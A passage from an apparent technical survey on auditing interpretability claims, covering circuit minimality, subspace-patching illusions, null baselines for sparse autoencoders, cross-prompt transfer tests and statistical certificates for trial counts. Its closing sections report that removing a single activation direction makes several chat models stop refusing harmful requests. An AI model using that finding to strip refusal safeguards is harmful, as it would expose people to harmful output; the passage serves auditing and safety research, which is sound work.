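Minimality asks whether a proposed circuit contains passengers. Lan and colleagues write it as

$$\forall k \in C: \quad F_D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F_D(M, C)$$

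where *F*<sub>D</sub> measures how far the behaviour of circuit *C* is from that of the whole model *M* on a dataset *D*. The condition holds if dropping any single component makes the match worse.

A minimal circuit leaves out backup components, because the circuit works without them. That helps when explaining a behavior, but if a developer plans to remove a dangerous ability, the backups could still produce it after the circuit is gone. The auditor should therefore ask for every set of components that can produce the ability, not only the smallest.

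Barez and colleagues recommend repeating each causal test on random components of the same size, since removing any five heads does some damage. They also define a specificity score, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all tested behaviours. If removing the surname head lowers surname completion by 0.6 and two control tasks by 0.1 each, its specificity is 0.75. The score is misleadingly high if the component could never have affected the control tasks, so an auditor should pick controls that resemble the target, such as completing first names.

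According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They also acknowledge that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis. Auditors should therefore set the mark according to the intended use. Explaining 70% of the variance may be enough to decide where to place a monitor, but not to justify relying on a deletion.

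### When a patch works through an unused route

Many claims concern a direction in activation space rather than a whole head or layer. Researchers can patch a single direction by changing an activation only along it. If **a**<sub>A</sub> and **a**<sub>B</sub> are the activations on the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, and **v** is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$\mathbf{a}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a}_B + (\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{a}_A - \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{a}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

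*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows why the answer can change from Rome to Paris even if the model does not store the city along **v**.

A successful patch requires two things of **v**. The two prompts must differ along it, or the patch changes nothing, and movement along it must be able to affect the output. Makelov and colleagues observed that a direction can get each property from a different source. Let **d** be a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but which no later part of the model reads. Let **m** be a dormant direction, which would change the answer if it moved but which has the same value on both prompts. The model uses neither to tell the two landmarks apart. Now combine them, with **d** and **m** at right angles:

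$$\mathbf{v} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{m})$$

Putting this into the patching formula gives

$$\mathbf{a}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a}_B + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{a}_A - \mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{a}_B)(\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{m})$$

Suppose the activation along **d** is 10 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, and the activation along **m** is 0 for both. The patch adds 5 along each direction. The change along **d** has no effect on later layers, but the activation along **m** is now 5, a value that neither prompt produces. This can push the answer to Paris through a pathway the model was not using.

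This can easily happen in a layer of neurons, because the neurons affect the rest of the model only through one matrix, which maps their activations to a smaller space. Many directions therefore map to zero and are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the task with John and Mary. They used gradient descent, a search by small improvements, to look for a direction whose patch changed the model's answer. They found one in a layer of neurons, and it appeared to encode the positions of the names. But that layer contributes almost nothing to the task, according to Wang and colleagues' analysis.

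The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact in a model by editing a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues found this in 2023, using small, targeted changes to one weight matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also succeed by activating a dormant route. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

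The same mathematics can also be described as a layer containing two directions that both carry the information and whose effects normally cancel out. The patch changes the activation along only one of them, so their effects no longer cancel. On this reading, the patched direction does represent something. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent but find it implausible that models maintain such perfectly balanced pairs. Their results suggest that nearly every layer of neurons between two communicating components would need such a pair.

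An auditor can test for the illusion by patching the whole layer. If that does not change the answer but patching one direction does, the direction probably works through a dormant route. The auditor can also remove the part of **v** that later layers cannot read and patch again along what is left. This should still change the answer if the model really uses the direction. It will have no effect if the remaining part is purely dormant, because the two prompts do not differ along that part.

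Makelov and colleagues still see a use for subspace patching. In the same task, they found a direction that does carry the position of the names, and they confirmed it by tracing how other components write and read it. They also argue that patching is less prone to the illusion in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The refusal direction lies in the residual stream, so this error is less likely there. Arditi and colleagues chose that direction from a set of candidates by its effect on refusal, but they computed each candidate as a difference of averages rather than optimizing it by gradient descent.

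### Null baselines

A method that finds structure everywhere can't show where structure actually exists. To check for this problem, auditors can use a null baseline, running the same method where there should be nothing to find.

The idea entered the field through work on image classifiers. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly led a network to its answer, such as the ears in a photograph of a dog. As Makelov and colleagues recount, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular saliency methods gave results that did not depend on whether the network had been trained. The highlighted ears looked convincing, but they could not be evidence of what the network had learned. Lan and colleagues list skipping such checks as a common pitfall of interpretability. They suggest random models, scrambled labels and shuffled weights as baselines, and an auditor should confirm that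 the method's results get worse on them.

**SAEs on random networks.** Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

- the normal trained model;
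- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained tables that convert tokens to numbers and back;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 random features from each SAE with a standard automatic method. A language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "nouns related to economic development", based on the passages where the feature is most active. It then gets new passages with some words marked and judges from the description whether the marks show where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is chance.

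In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of SAE reconstruction quality were also broadly similar. The smallest randomised models did relatively badly compared with their trained counterparts, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

The features themselves differed, however. Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature responded to one token or to many. In the trained models, but not the randomised ones, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. One feature of a randomised network responded to the word "tasks" and another to "Stark", whether in Tony Stark or Starkville. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and also had descriptions that scored well.

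This supports a reply that other researchers made when the result first circulated. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that features for single tokens still appear in a random network and are the easiest to describe, so they raise the average score. The same commenter quoted Anthropic's 2023 check on a one-layer model with random weights. That model also had many single-token features, but Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of the rest and concluded that training creates richer structure. Heap and colleagues note that automatic scores did separate random from trained models in Anthropic's study.

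Heap and colleagues largely agree with the reply. They titled an early version of their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but changed the published title to fault the metrics. They also say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. Their result still matters for an audit because it rules out the common argument that a high average score shows the features reflect something the model learned.

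Their examples also show the risk for a single feature. In the first layer of the trained Pythia-6.9b, one feature was described as being about protection, safety and measures to prevent harm. In all the examples shown, it was active on the word "Security", as in *Journal of Cyber Security* and an advertisement for security jobs. A developer relying on that description might expect the feature to respond to an account of someone disabling an alarm, but nothing in those examples suggests that it would. Before trusting a feature labelled "security bypass", an auditor should test it on passages that describe a bypass without using the obvious words, and on harmless passages that use them.

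**SAEs with random parts.** In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction that each feature adds back to the activations. The researchers compared normal SAEs with three baselines. The first had a decoder frozen at random directions. The second had a frozen random encoder, so random numbers largely determined when each feature was active. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

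The SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens of text, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three runs for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing related facts.

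| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored about 0.88 on automatic descriptions, and the trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that the metrics therefore can't be used to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

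Saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAE is too strong, because the paper's headline comparison takes the best baseline for each metric. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline in the table does as well as the trained SAE on every metric. Across all models and layers, the paper's significance tests favour the trained SAE in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

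The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a learned direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE had plenty of room to learn. In the frozen-decoder version, the encoder could still learn when to activate each feature, which is what probing and automatic descriptions measure. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for those two metrics, and it did worse, with only about 30% of its features having descriptions that scored above 0.7.

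The editing score has a different weakness. It averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama, the trained SAE scored 0.53 and one baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.49. The score fails to separate good SAEs from bad ones in these cases because even the trained SAE hardly edits anything.

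Korznikov and colleagues also tested reconstruction where they knew the right answer, and the results strengthen the case against using it as evidence. They built artificial activations by adding up a few features at a time from a list of 3,200, and trained four types of SAE to recover the list. When feature frequencies varied realistically, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A safety team may be looking for a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of attack, and a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the SAE has found it.

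Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They advise anyone who proposes a new SAE to train the three baselines on the same data, apply the same metrics, repeat the runs where possible, and look at the size of the gap on each metric rather than a single pass or fail. Small gaps need particular care. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard set of SAE metrics and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Scores on the others varied more than expected when Chanin repeated the evaluation and changed only the random seed.

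Null baselines are easy to build for other kinds of claim too. To check the refusal direction, an auditor could split the harmless instructions into two random halves, subtract one half's average activation from the other's, and scale the result to the size of the real direction. Adding this meaningless direction should not make the model refuse. If it does, the original effect might come from the size of the added direction rather than from what it represents.

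### A role claim that passes three tests and fails the fourth

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, put these checks together in one study of attention heads. It arranges the evidence for a head's role as a ladder of four rungs:

1. *Necessity:* removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. *Decodability:* a probe can read information about the task from the head's activations.
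3. *Same-prompt repair:* after the head has been removed, putting its original activations back undoes the damage.
4. *Cross-prompt transfer:* moving the head's activations into a different prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's task there.

The rungs of the ladder are separate kinds of evidence rather than a fixed sequence, and an attention head can pass any one of them without passing the next.

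Quirke studied three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. This gives 15 combinations of model and question family, which Quirke calls cells. Quirke ran the full transfer test with its controls on about eight of them.

In the time-arithmetic case, the suspected role of certain heads in Qwen is to carry the choice between adding and subtracting. For example, "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" requires adding, while "What time is it 3 hours before 2:00?" requires subtracting.

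On the first rung, Quirke removed the five heads that mattered most for time questions. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875 nats, which cut its probability to less than a sixth of its former value. The largest drop for any other family of questions was 0.486 nats, so the effect was fairly specific.

On the second rung, probes on the selected heads identified a question's family with accuracies between 0.77 and 0.91 across Qwen's families. This is the weakest part of the example because recognising a question about time is easier than telling addition from subtraction, and Quirke reports no separate accuracy for the leading head on either task.

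On the third rung, Quirke restored the activations of that leading head, which is in the first layer. Restoring them while the model read the question repaired 0.82 of the damage, compared with only 0.06 when they were restored while the model produced the answer. The head therefore acts while the model reads the question, which is when a model would have to register whether to add or subtract.

Many researchers would already conclude that the head selects the operation. The fourth rung tests this directly. Quirke copied the head's activations from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. If the head carries "add", the model should move towards the answer to the addition, which is 5:00 in the example above. The log-probability of that answer did rise, by 1.209 nats, which more than tripled its probability.

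The control shows why this is not enough. Quirke also patched in activations from a question that asked for the *same* operation as the target but differed in its wording or context. This patch could not have switched the operation, yet it raised the score of the source question's answer by 1.338 nats, more than the real test had. The scores of other candidate answers also rose, including ones that were wrong under either operation. The patch had transferred general information about the source question, and the operation was at most one part of that.

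A head that passes on the words of the question would produce all of the first three results. Removing it would damage the answer because the model would lose part of the question. A probe could read the topic from it because the topic is in the words. Restoring it would repair the damage because the same words would come back. None of these tests can distinguish the role claim, that the head carries the operation, from the alternative that it carries the question. The transfer test can, but only with the control. Without the control, a rise of 1.209 nats would have looked like a success.

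Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the third rung while the model read the question, and all eight failed the fourth. In some, the transfer had almost no effect. For one head in Mistral, restoring its activations repaired all of the damage on date questions, but moving them to another question changed the score by only 0.001 nats. For one in Llama, the transfer moved the score 0.21 nats in the wrong direction. In others, as with the time questions, the controls changed the score about as much as the real test did.

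Quirke also counts a small shift in scores as a failure if the model's answer stays the same. Part of one head in Qwen carried information about ordering, such as largest versus smallest. Injecting it raised the score of the transferred answer by 0.222 nats, and a stronger injection had a larger effect. But on ten questions where the model was nearly undecided, the injection never changed the answer. The head has some influence, but too little to support the claim that it selects the operation.

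Quirke ran positive controls to check that the transfer method could succeed where there was something to transfer, since a failed transfer tells us little if the method always fails. The method succeeded in two settings. In Qwen, adding a known task direction to a prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. In a tiny model built to add and subtract single digits, adding a direction for one operation raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random direction of the same size reached 0.33.

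Neither setting closely resembles the main experiment. In the first, the prompt left the task open, so the transferred direction did not have to override an instruction. When Quirke added the same direction to a prompt that explicitly specified the opposite, it had no effect. The second setting did involve overriding an instruction, but in a two-layer model. It worked in only one of three training runs because the other two models never formed a compact signal to transfer. Both controls also used directions in the residual stream, while the main experiment moved the outputs of attention heads. Nobody has yet shown that the method would detect an operation carried by a head in a full-sized model when the prompt specifies something else.

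The failures therefore count against specific claims about specific heads, but they do not show that these models lack a portable signal for "add", which could sit in the neurons, in the residual stream or across many heads. Quirke looked for one in Qwen's residual stream using two-step sums such as (*a* ± *b*) × *c*. A probe easily identified the inner operation, but adding its direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The same test on Llama broke down before giving a result. The study also has only 25 questions per family and reports most of the transfer results for heads without the confidence intervals an audit would need.

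The fourth rung may be too strict for some safeguards, because a head could play a real part in addition without holding an "add" operation that works in any prompt. The second rung is enough for a monitor. Steering, however, adds a direction to conversations the researcher has never seen, which is effectively a cross-prompt transfer, so a developer who plans to steer should insist on the fourth rung. The refusal direction has stronger evidence on this rung than Quirke's heads, since adding it to harmless requests produced refusals. An auditor would still want to see the matched controls alongside that result.

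### The checks side by side

| Check | What a pass licenses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The activation carries a difference between the two prompts that later layers use | What the difference is; whether another corruption, metric or site would point elsewhere |
| Necessity | The model relies on the part under this kind of ablation | What the part contributes |
| Sufficiency | The part can produce the behaviour against the chosen background | Whether the intact model produces it this way |
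| Minimality | The circuit has no passengers | Backups outside the circuit |
| Patching a direction | Moving activations along the direction changes the answer | Whether the model normally uses that direction |
| Null baseline | The score depends on something learned | Whether a particular feature has the right label |
| Decodability | The information is readable at this point | Whether the model uses it |
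| Same-prompt repair | The part's own activations undo the damage at these positions | Which of their contents the model needed |
| Cross-prompt transfer with matched controls | The activations carry the claimed content into the tested prompts | Other prompts and other parts of the model |

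## How many trials an audit needs

Quirke used 25 questions per family, and Arditi and colleagues tested removing the refusal direction on 100 harmful instructions. A claim tested on so few prompts can pass or fail by luck, so an auditor has to decide how many trials to run before declaring it true. A trial is one intervention on one prompt, such as patching an attention head and checking whether the answer changes.

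### Why a hundred prompts can mislead

Suppose someone claims that patching a certain head changes the answer on more than 90% of prompts, but the true rate is 89.5%. In a test on 100 random prompts, this false claim will still pass about 39% of the time, because patching will change the answer on at least 91 of them. If an auditor tests 20 such heads, each on its own 100 prompts, at least one is almost certain to pass. Watching the running score and stopping when it looks good also makes a false claim more likely to pass.

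He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. For GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, they computed the result of every relevant intervention on 2,048 pairs of prompts, so they knew the true success rates. They then set the pass mark half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best set of attention heads, so that no set should pass. When they scored all the candidate sets on the same 100 prompts, at least one passed 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, at least one still passed 16% of the time.

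These claims were designed to be near misses. In another experiment, He and colleagues tested 855 false claims, most of them false by more than two points, and scores from 100 prompts wrongly confirmed 12% of them. Scores from the search that had picked the heads wrongly confirmed 18%, even though they came from 256 pairs of prompts. The search had chosen those heads because they did well on those same pairs.

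The sample also affects which parts look important. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the effect of a single connection in GPT-2 small varies a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. They then resampled their prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, the overlap between two circuits (the connections they share, divided by all the connections in either) averaged only 0.56, compared with 0.79 when they drew new datasets instead. Resampling with replacement leaves out about a third of the original prompts, so the lower figure probably exaggerates the problem. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap exceeds 0.8 under resampling.

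Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this kind of instability. They delete examples at random, search for the circuit again, and repeat this many times. A component enters the final circuit if it appears in more than a share *τ* of the searches, and they leave it undecided if the searches disagree too much. With high confidence, the decisions they do make would stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

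$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and *p*<sub>del</sub> is the chance of deleting each example. Deleting 90% of the examples each time and requiring 95% agreement, for instance, protects against five edits. The resulting circuits were smaller and often more accurate on new kinds of data. But if nearly every photograph of a crocodile also shows water, a neuron that detects water could pass too, because five edits would not change that pattern.

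In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan use software verification to prove, without sampling, that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs, such as every slight variation of an image. Their experiments were on vision models, but auditors of language models mostly have to rely on samples of prompts.

### Intervals that survive repeated checking

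Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to put error bars on such samples. The auditor begins by writing the score as an average over stated inputs and stated interventions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

Here *X* is an input drawn from the distribution 𝒟, *I* is an intervention drawn from the distribution Π, and *Y* is the score of one trial, between 0 and 1. For the surname head, 𝒟 could be short English stories, Π could be "always patch this head", and *Y* could be the share of the lost behaviour that the patch restores. Choosing different stories or interventions changes the claim.

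If the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding gives a sufficient number. To estimate θ to within ±*ε*, with a chance of error of at most *α*, it is enough to run

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

trials. At *α* = 0.05, this comes to 738 trials for a margin of five percentage points and about 18,400 for a margin of one.

Auditors rarely wait until the end to look at their results, though. An ordinary 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value each time someone computes it, so an auditor who checks often enough and stops at a convenient moment can have a much higher chance of error. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals *C*<sub>n</sub>, one for each number of trials, that satisfies

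$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The 5% now covers all the checks together, so the auditor can stop at any time. The simplest way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% among the checks, with a smaller share for each later one. This works for any scores between 0 and 1, but the intervals are wide.

Asiaee's preferred method gives narrower ones. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the score of each trial, at odds that would be fair if the true average were *m*. After *n* trials the gambler has

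$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t - m)\big)$$

where *λ*<sub>t</sub> is the size of each bet, fixed before the score *Y*<sub>t</sub> is known. If *m* really is the average, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor therefore rules out every value of *m* at which the gambler would have reached $20, and the values that remain form the interval. When the scores hardly vary, the gambler gets rich quickly at the wrong values and the interval shrinks fast.

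Asiaee tested this on a small image classifier by checking the interval after every ten trials and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95% intervals contained the true average 96.6% of the time.

The method also lets an auditor concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as the scores are reweighted to match the original Π. This didn't save trials in Asiaee's experiments. Random sampling took a median of 88 trials to show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, while sampling guided by earlier failures took 118. Certifying that a borderline explanation scored above 90% took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 trials, respectively. There were only five runs of each, and the results varied widely.

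Similar methods exist for auditing behaviour. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), Zhou, Vossler and colleagues test both the hypothesis that a system has no failure modes and the opposite hypothesis that the auditor will find one. An audit can therefore end in a pass, a failure or no verdict.

### Results on digits and on GPT-2

Asiaee's main test used a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The explanations were simplified versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. In each trial, Asiaee replaced the activations of a random selection of the retained units with those from another image, in both the full and the simplified network. The trial succeeded if the two networks still gave the same answer.

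When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, one simplified network with 256 units agreed with the original in 99.0% of trials. The betting method certified agreement of at least 90% after 64 trials, while the simpler method needed 1,141. When the chance of a swap rose to 50%, the same simplified network's agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90%.

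The second test was on GPT-2 small and the task with John and Mary. Asiaee measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned when a circuit's activations were restored. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average, and the betting method certified recovery of at least 90% after 102 trials and at least 95% after 357. A circuit of only three heads recovered 96.4% and needed 110 and 840 trials for the same two certificates. Because both circuits pass, a certificate at either level is no evidence that the other ten heads matter. An auditor could test whether they do by running both circuits on the same prompts and building a confidence sequence for the difference in recovery.

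These recovery scores count anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. That stops prompts with a tiny denominator from dominating the average, but it hides how far a patch pushed the answer in the wrong direction.

Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. If a patch works through a dormant route, as in the examples from Makelov and colleagues, more trials will only give a more precise estimate of the misleading effect.

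### The minimum price of a certificate

Asiaee's method lets an auditor know when to stop, and he and colleagues worked out how soon any valid method could stop. They define a certificate as a rule that lets the auditor stop after any trial and declare the claim true. If the claim is false, the probability of declaring it true must be at most *α*. This limit must hold whatever the network is doing and however the auditor chooses the trials.

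The number of trials depends on how hard it is to tell the real network from one in which the claim is false. Let *θ* now stand for the real mechanism and *θ′* for any mechanism that would falsify the claim. The auditor can choose among several kinds of trial *a*, and spends a share *w*<sub>a</sub> of the trials on each. The information distance is

$$D^* = \max_{w}\;\inf_{\theta'}\;\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

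The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average evidence that one trial of kind *a* provides for *θ* over *θ′*. *D*\* is therefore the average evidence per trial, under the best mix of trials, against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out.

For a certificate at *α* = 0.05, the auditor needs evidence of roughly 20 to 1 against every falsifying mechanism. On a logarithmic scale this is ln 20, or about 3. Each trial adds at most *D*\* on average against the hardest one, so any certificate that is sure to succeed eventually must satisfy

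$$\text{expected number of trials} \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

The formula becomes much simpler for a claim about one success rate. If the true rate is *p* and the claim is that it exceeds *c*, the nearest falsifying mechanism succeeds at exactly the rate *c*, and

$$D^* = p\ln\frac{p}{c} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

One example is the claim that a patch succeeds on more than 90% of prompts. If the true rate is 95%, *D*\* is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10), or 0.0167, and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, *D*\* is 0.00057 and the minimum is about 5,200.

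| True success rate | *D*\* for the claim "above 90%" | Minimum trials on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.105 | 29 |
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | 21,000 |

Even a patch that never fails needs 29 trials to support a claim of "above 90%" at 95% confidence, because a patch that works 90% of the time has a better than 5% chance of succeeding 28 times in a row. When the true success rate is close to the pass mark, halving the gap between them quadruples the number of trials. The audit needs far fewer trials if a weaker claim is enough for the safeguard. With a true rate of 91%, certifying "above 80%" takes at least 66 trials.

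These are minimums for a perfectly efficient method. The live audits that He and colleagues ran on language models needed a median of three times the minimum number of trials, so an auditor who expects a true rate of 91% should plan for about 16,000.

*D*\* can also be zero, and then no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues built two small networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs at a particular delay, although one contains feedback loops and the other doesn't. Trials that record only those inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. Recording one internal unit as well gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

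### Certifying circuits in seven language models

He and colleagues then tried the method on seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models did the John and Mary task, recalled the capital of a country, and answered multiple-choice questions. A typical claim was that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts. In each trial, they replaced those heads' outputs on one prompt with their outputs on a second prompt that had a different answer. The trial succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer.

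Before the live trials, they searched for promising sets of heads, tested them on a pilot sample, and registered the claims and the number of trials they expected to need. They audited 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the range they had predicted. The three claims they couldn't certify all involved a pass mark of 98% in the smallest model. The sets of heads they tested most had succeeded in 98.0% to 98.1% of trials, too close to the pass mark to settle even with 200,000 trials per claim.

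The high pass rate is weak evidence of how often published claims about circuits are true, because He and colleagues only registered claims that had already passed in the pilot by more than 0.2 percentage points, on simple tasks that the models performed almost perfectly. They did show that certificates are practical to obtain and that a pilot can predict how many trials they will need. The search and pilot used about 8 million interventions, compared with 335,000 in the live audits of these claims, although the earlier interventions took less computation to run.

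The number of trials an audit needs also depends on how the claim is worded. A single example can establish that some set of at most three heads is enough, but showing that no pair of heads is enough requires evidence against every pair, which took between 110,000 and 330,000 trials per model. Ruling out backups before deleting a circuit is harder still, because that claim covers every remaining set of components, and there are far more of those than there are pairs of heads.

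### A statistical audit of refusal

He and colleagues used the same procedure to audit the finding that a single direction mediates refusal. They tested this claim in the same seven models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two of SmolLM2, and Granite 3.1. The two SmolLM2 models refused only 6% and 48% of harmful requests to begin with, so the main results cover only the other five.

The prompts came from the sets that Arditi and colleagues released. The audit populations were 572 harmful instructions for removal and 1,000 harmless instructions for addition. A response counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained one of 23 stock phrases, such as "I cannot".

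For each of the five models, He and colleagues registered two kinds of claim:

- some direction exists whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests without refusing, with a probability above the pass mark;
- some direction exists whose addition makes the model refuse harmless requests, with a probability above the pass mark.

Each kind had pass marks of 50%, 75% and 90%, which gives 30 claims across the five models. All 30 were certified. The table shows the number of trials needed at the 90% mark and the refusal rates measured on the whole audit population.

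| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after removal | Trials | Harmless requests refused, before → after addition | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7% → 1.4% | 200 | 7.5% → 94.5% | 886 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.6% → 0.2% | 120 | 6.9% → 97.9% | 120 |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8% → 0.5% | 192 | 0.9% → 98.0% | 328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.3% → 0.0% | 120 | 1.8% → 99.5% | 120 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 0.2% | 200 | 0.8% → 99.8% | 120 |

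The 886 trials for the smallest Qwen model are consistent with the theory. A true rate of 94.5% is fairly close to the pass mark and requires at least about 227 trials.

Live trials are only a small part of the work in an audit. Before auditing removal or addition in a model, He et al. generated between 2,760 and 4,680 responses to find promising directions, and another 1,200 in a pilot. A budget that covered only the certificate would be far too small.

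The certificates were also less useful here than they look from the numbers, because the populations were small. An auditor can run the chosen direction on all 572 harmful instructions, as He and colleagues did afterwards, and settle the claim for this population without statistics. For addition in the smallest Qwen model, the certificate took nearly as many trials as running all 1,000 harmless instructions would have. Certificates become more useful when the population is too large to run in full.

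### What the refusal certificates cover

Each certificate supports the claim that some direction works on more than the stated share of one population of prompts, in one model, under one definition of refusal. The 5% chance of error applies to each claim separately, although the full runs confirmed that all 30 were true of their populations.

The certificates do not show that altering the direction caused the final rate, because the claims make no comparison with the unaltered model. For example, He and colleagues certified that the smaller SmolLM2 model, with some direction removed, answers more than 90% of harmful requests without refusing, but it already did so for 94% of them with nothing removed. In the other five models, the refusal rates before the intervention make it clear that something changed. But the registered claims include no matched control, so a comparison with one has to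 come from other experiments.

They also do not rule out the possibility that the model was damaged, since nonsense would count as not refusing. He and colleagues recorded only whether each response was a refusal. This avoids storing harmful text, but anyone who wants to check the responses would have to generate them again.

The trials used instructions sampled at random from a fixed list, so the guarantee does not extend to other requests that a deployed model receives. Results may differ for jailbreaks, long conversations and requests in other languages, and more trials on the same list would not show whether they do.

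The certificates also don't show that the direction is unique. A pass requires only one working direction, so a model with a whole cone of them would pass too. A developer who wants to protect refusal from tampering would instead need to show that no direction can switch it off. He et al. did certify one claim of this form, that no direction on their list makes the SmolLM2 models refuse half of the harmless requests, but it doesn't cover directions outside the list.

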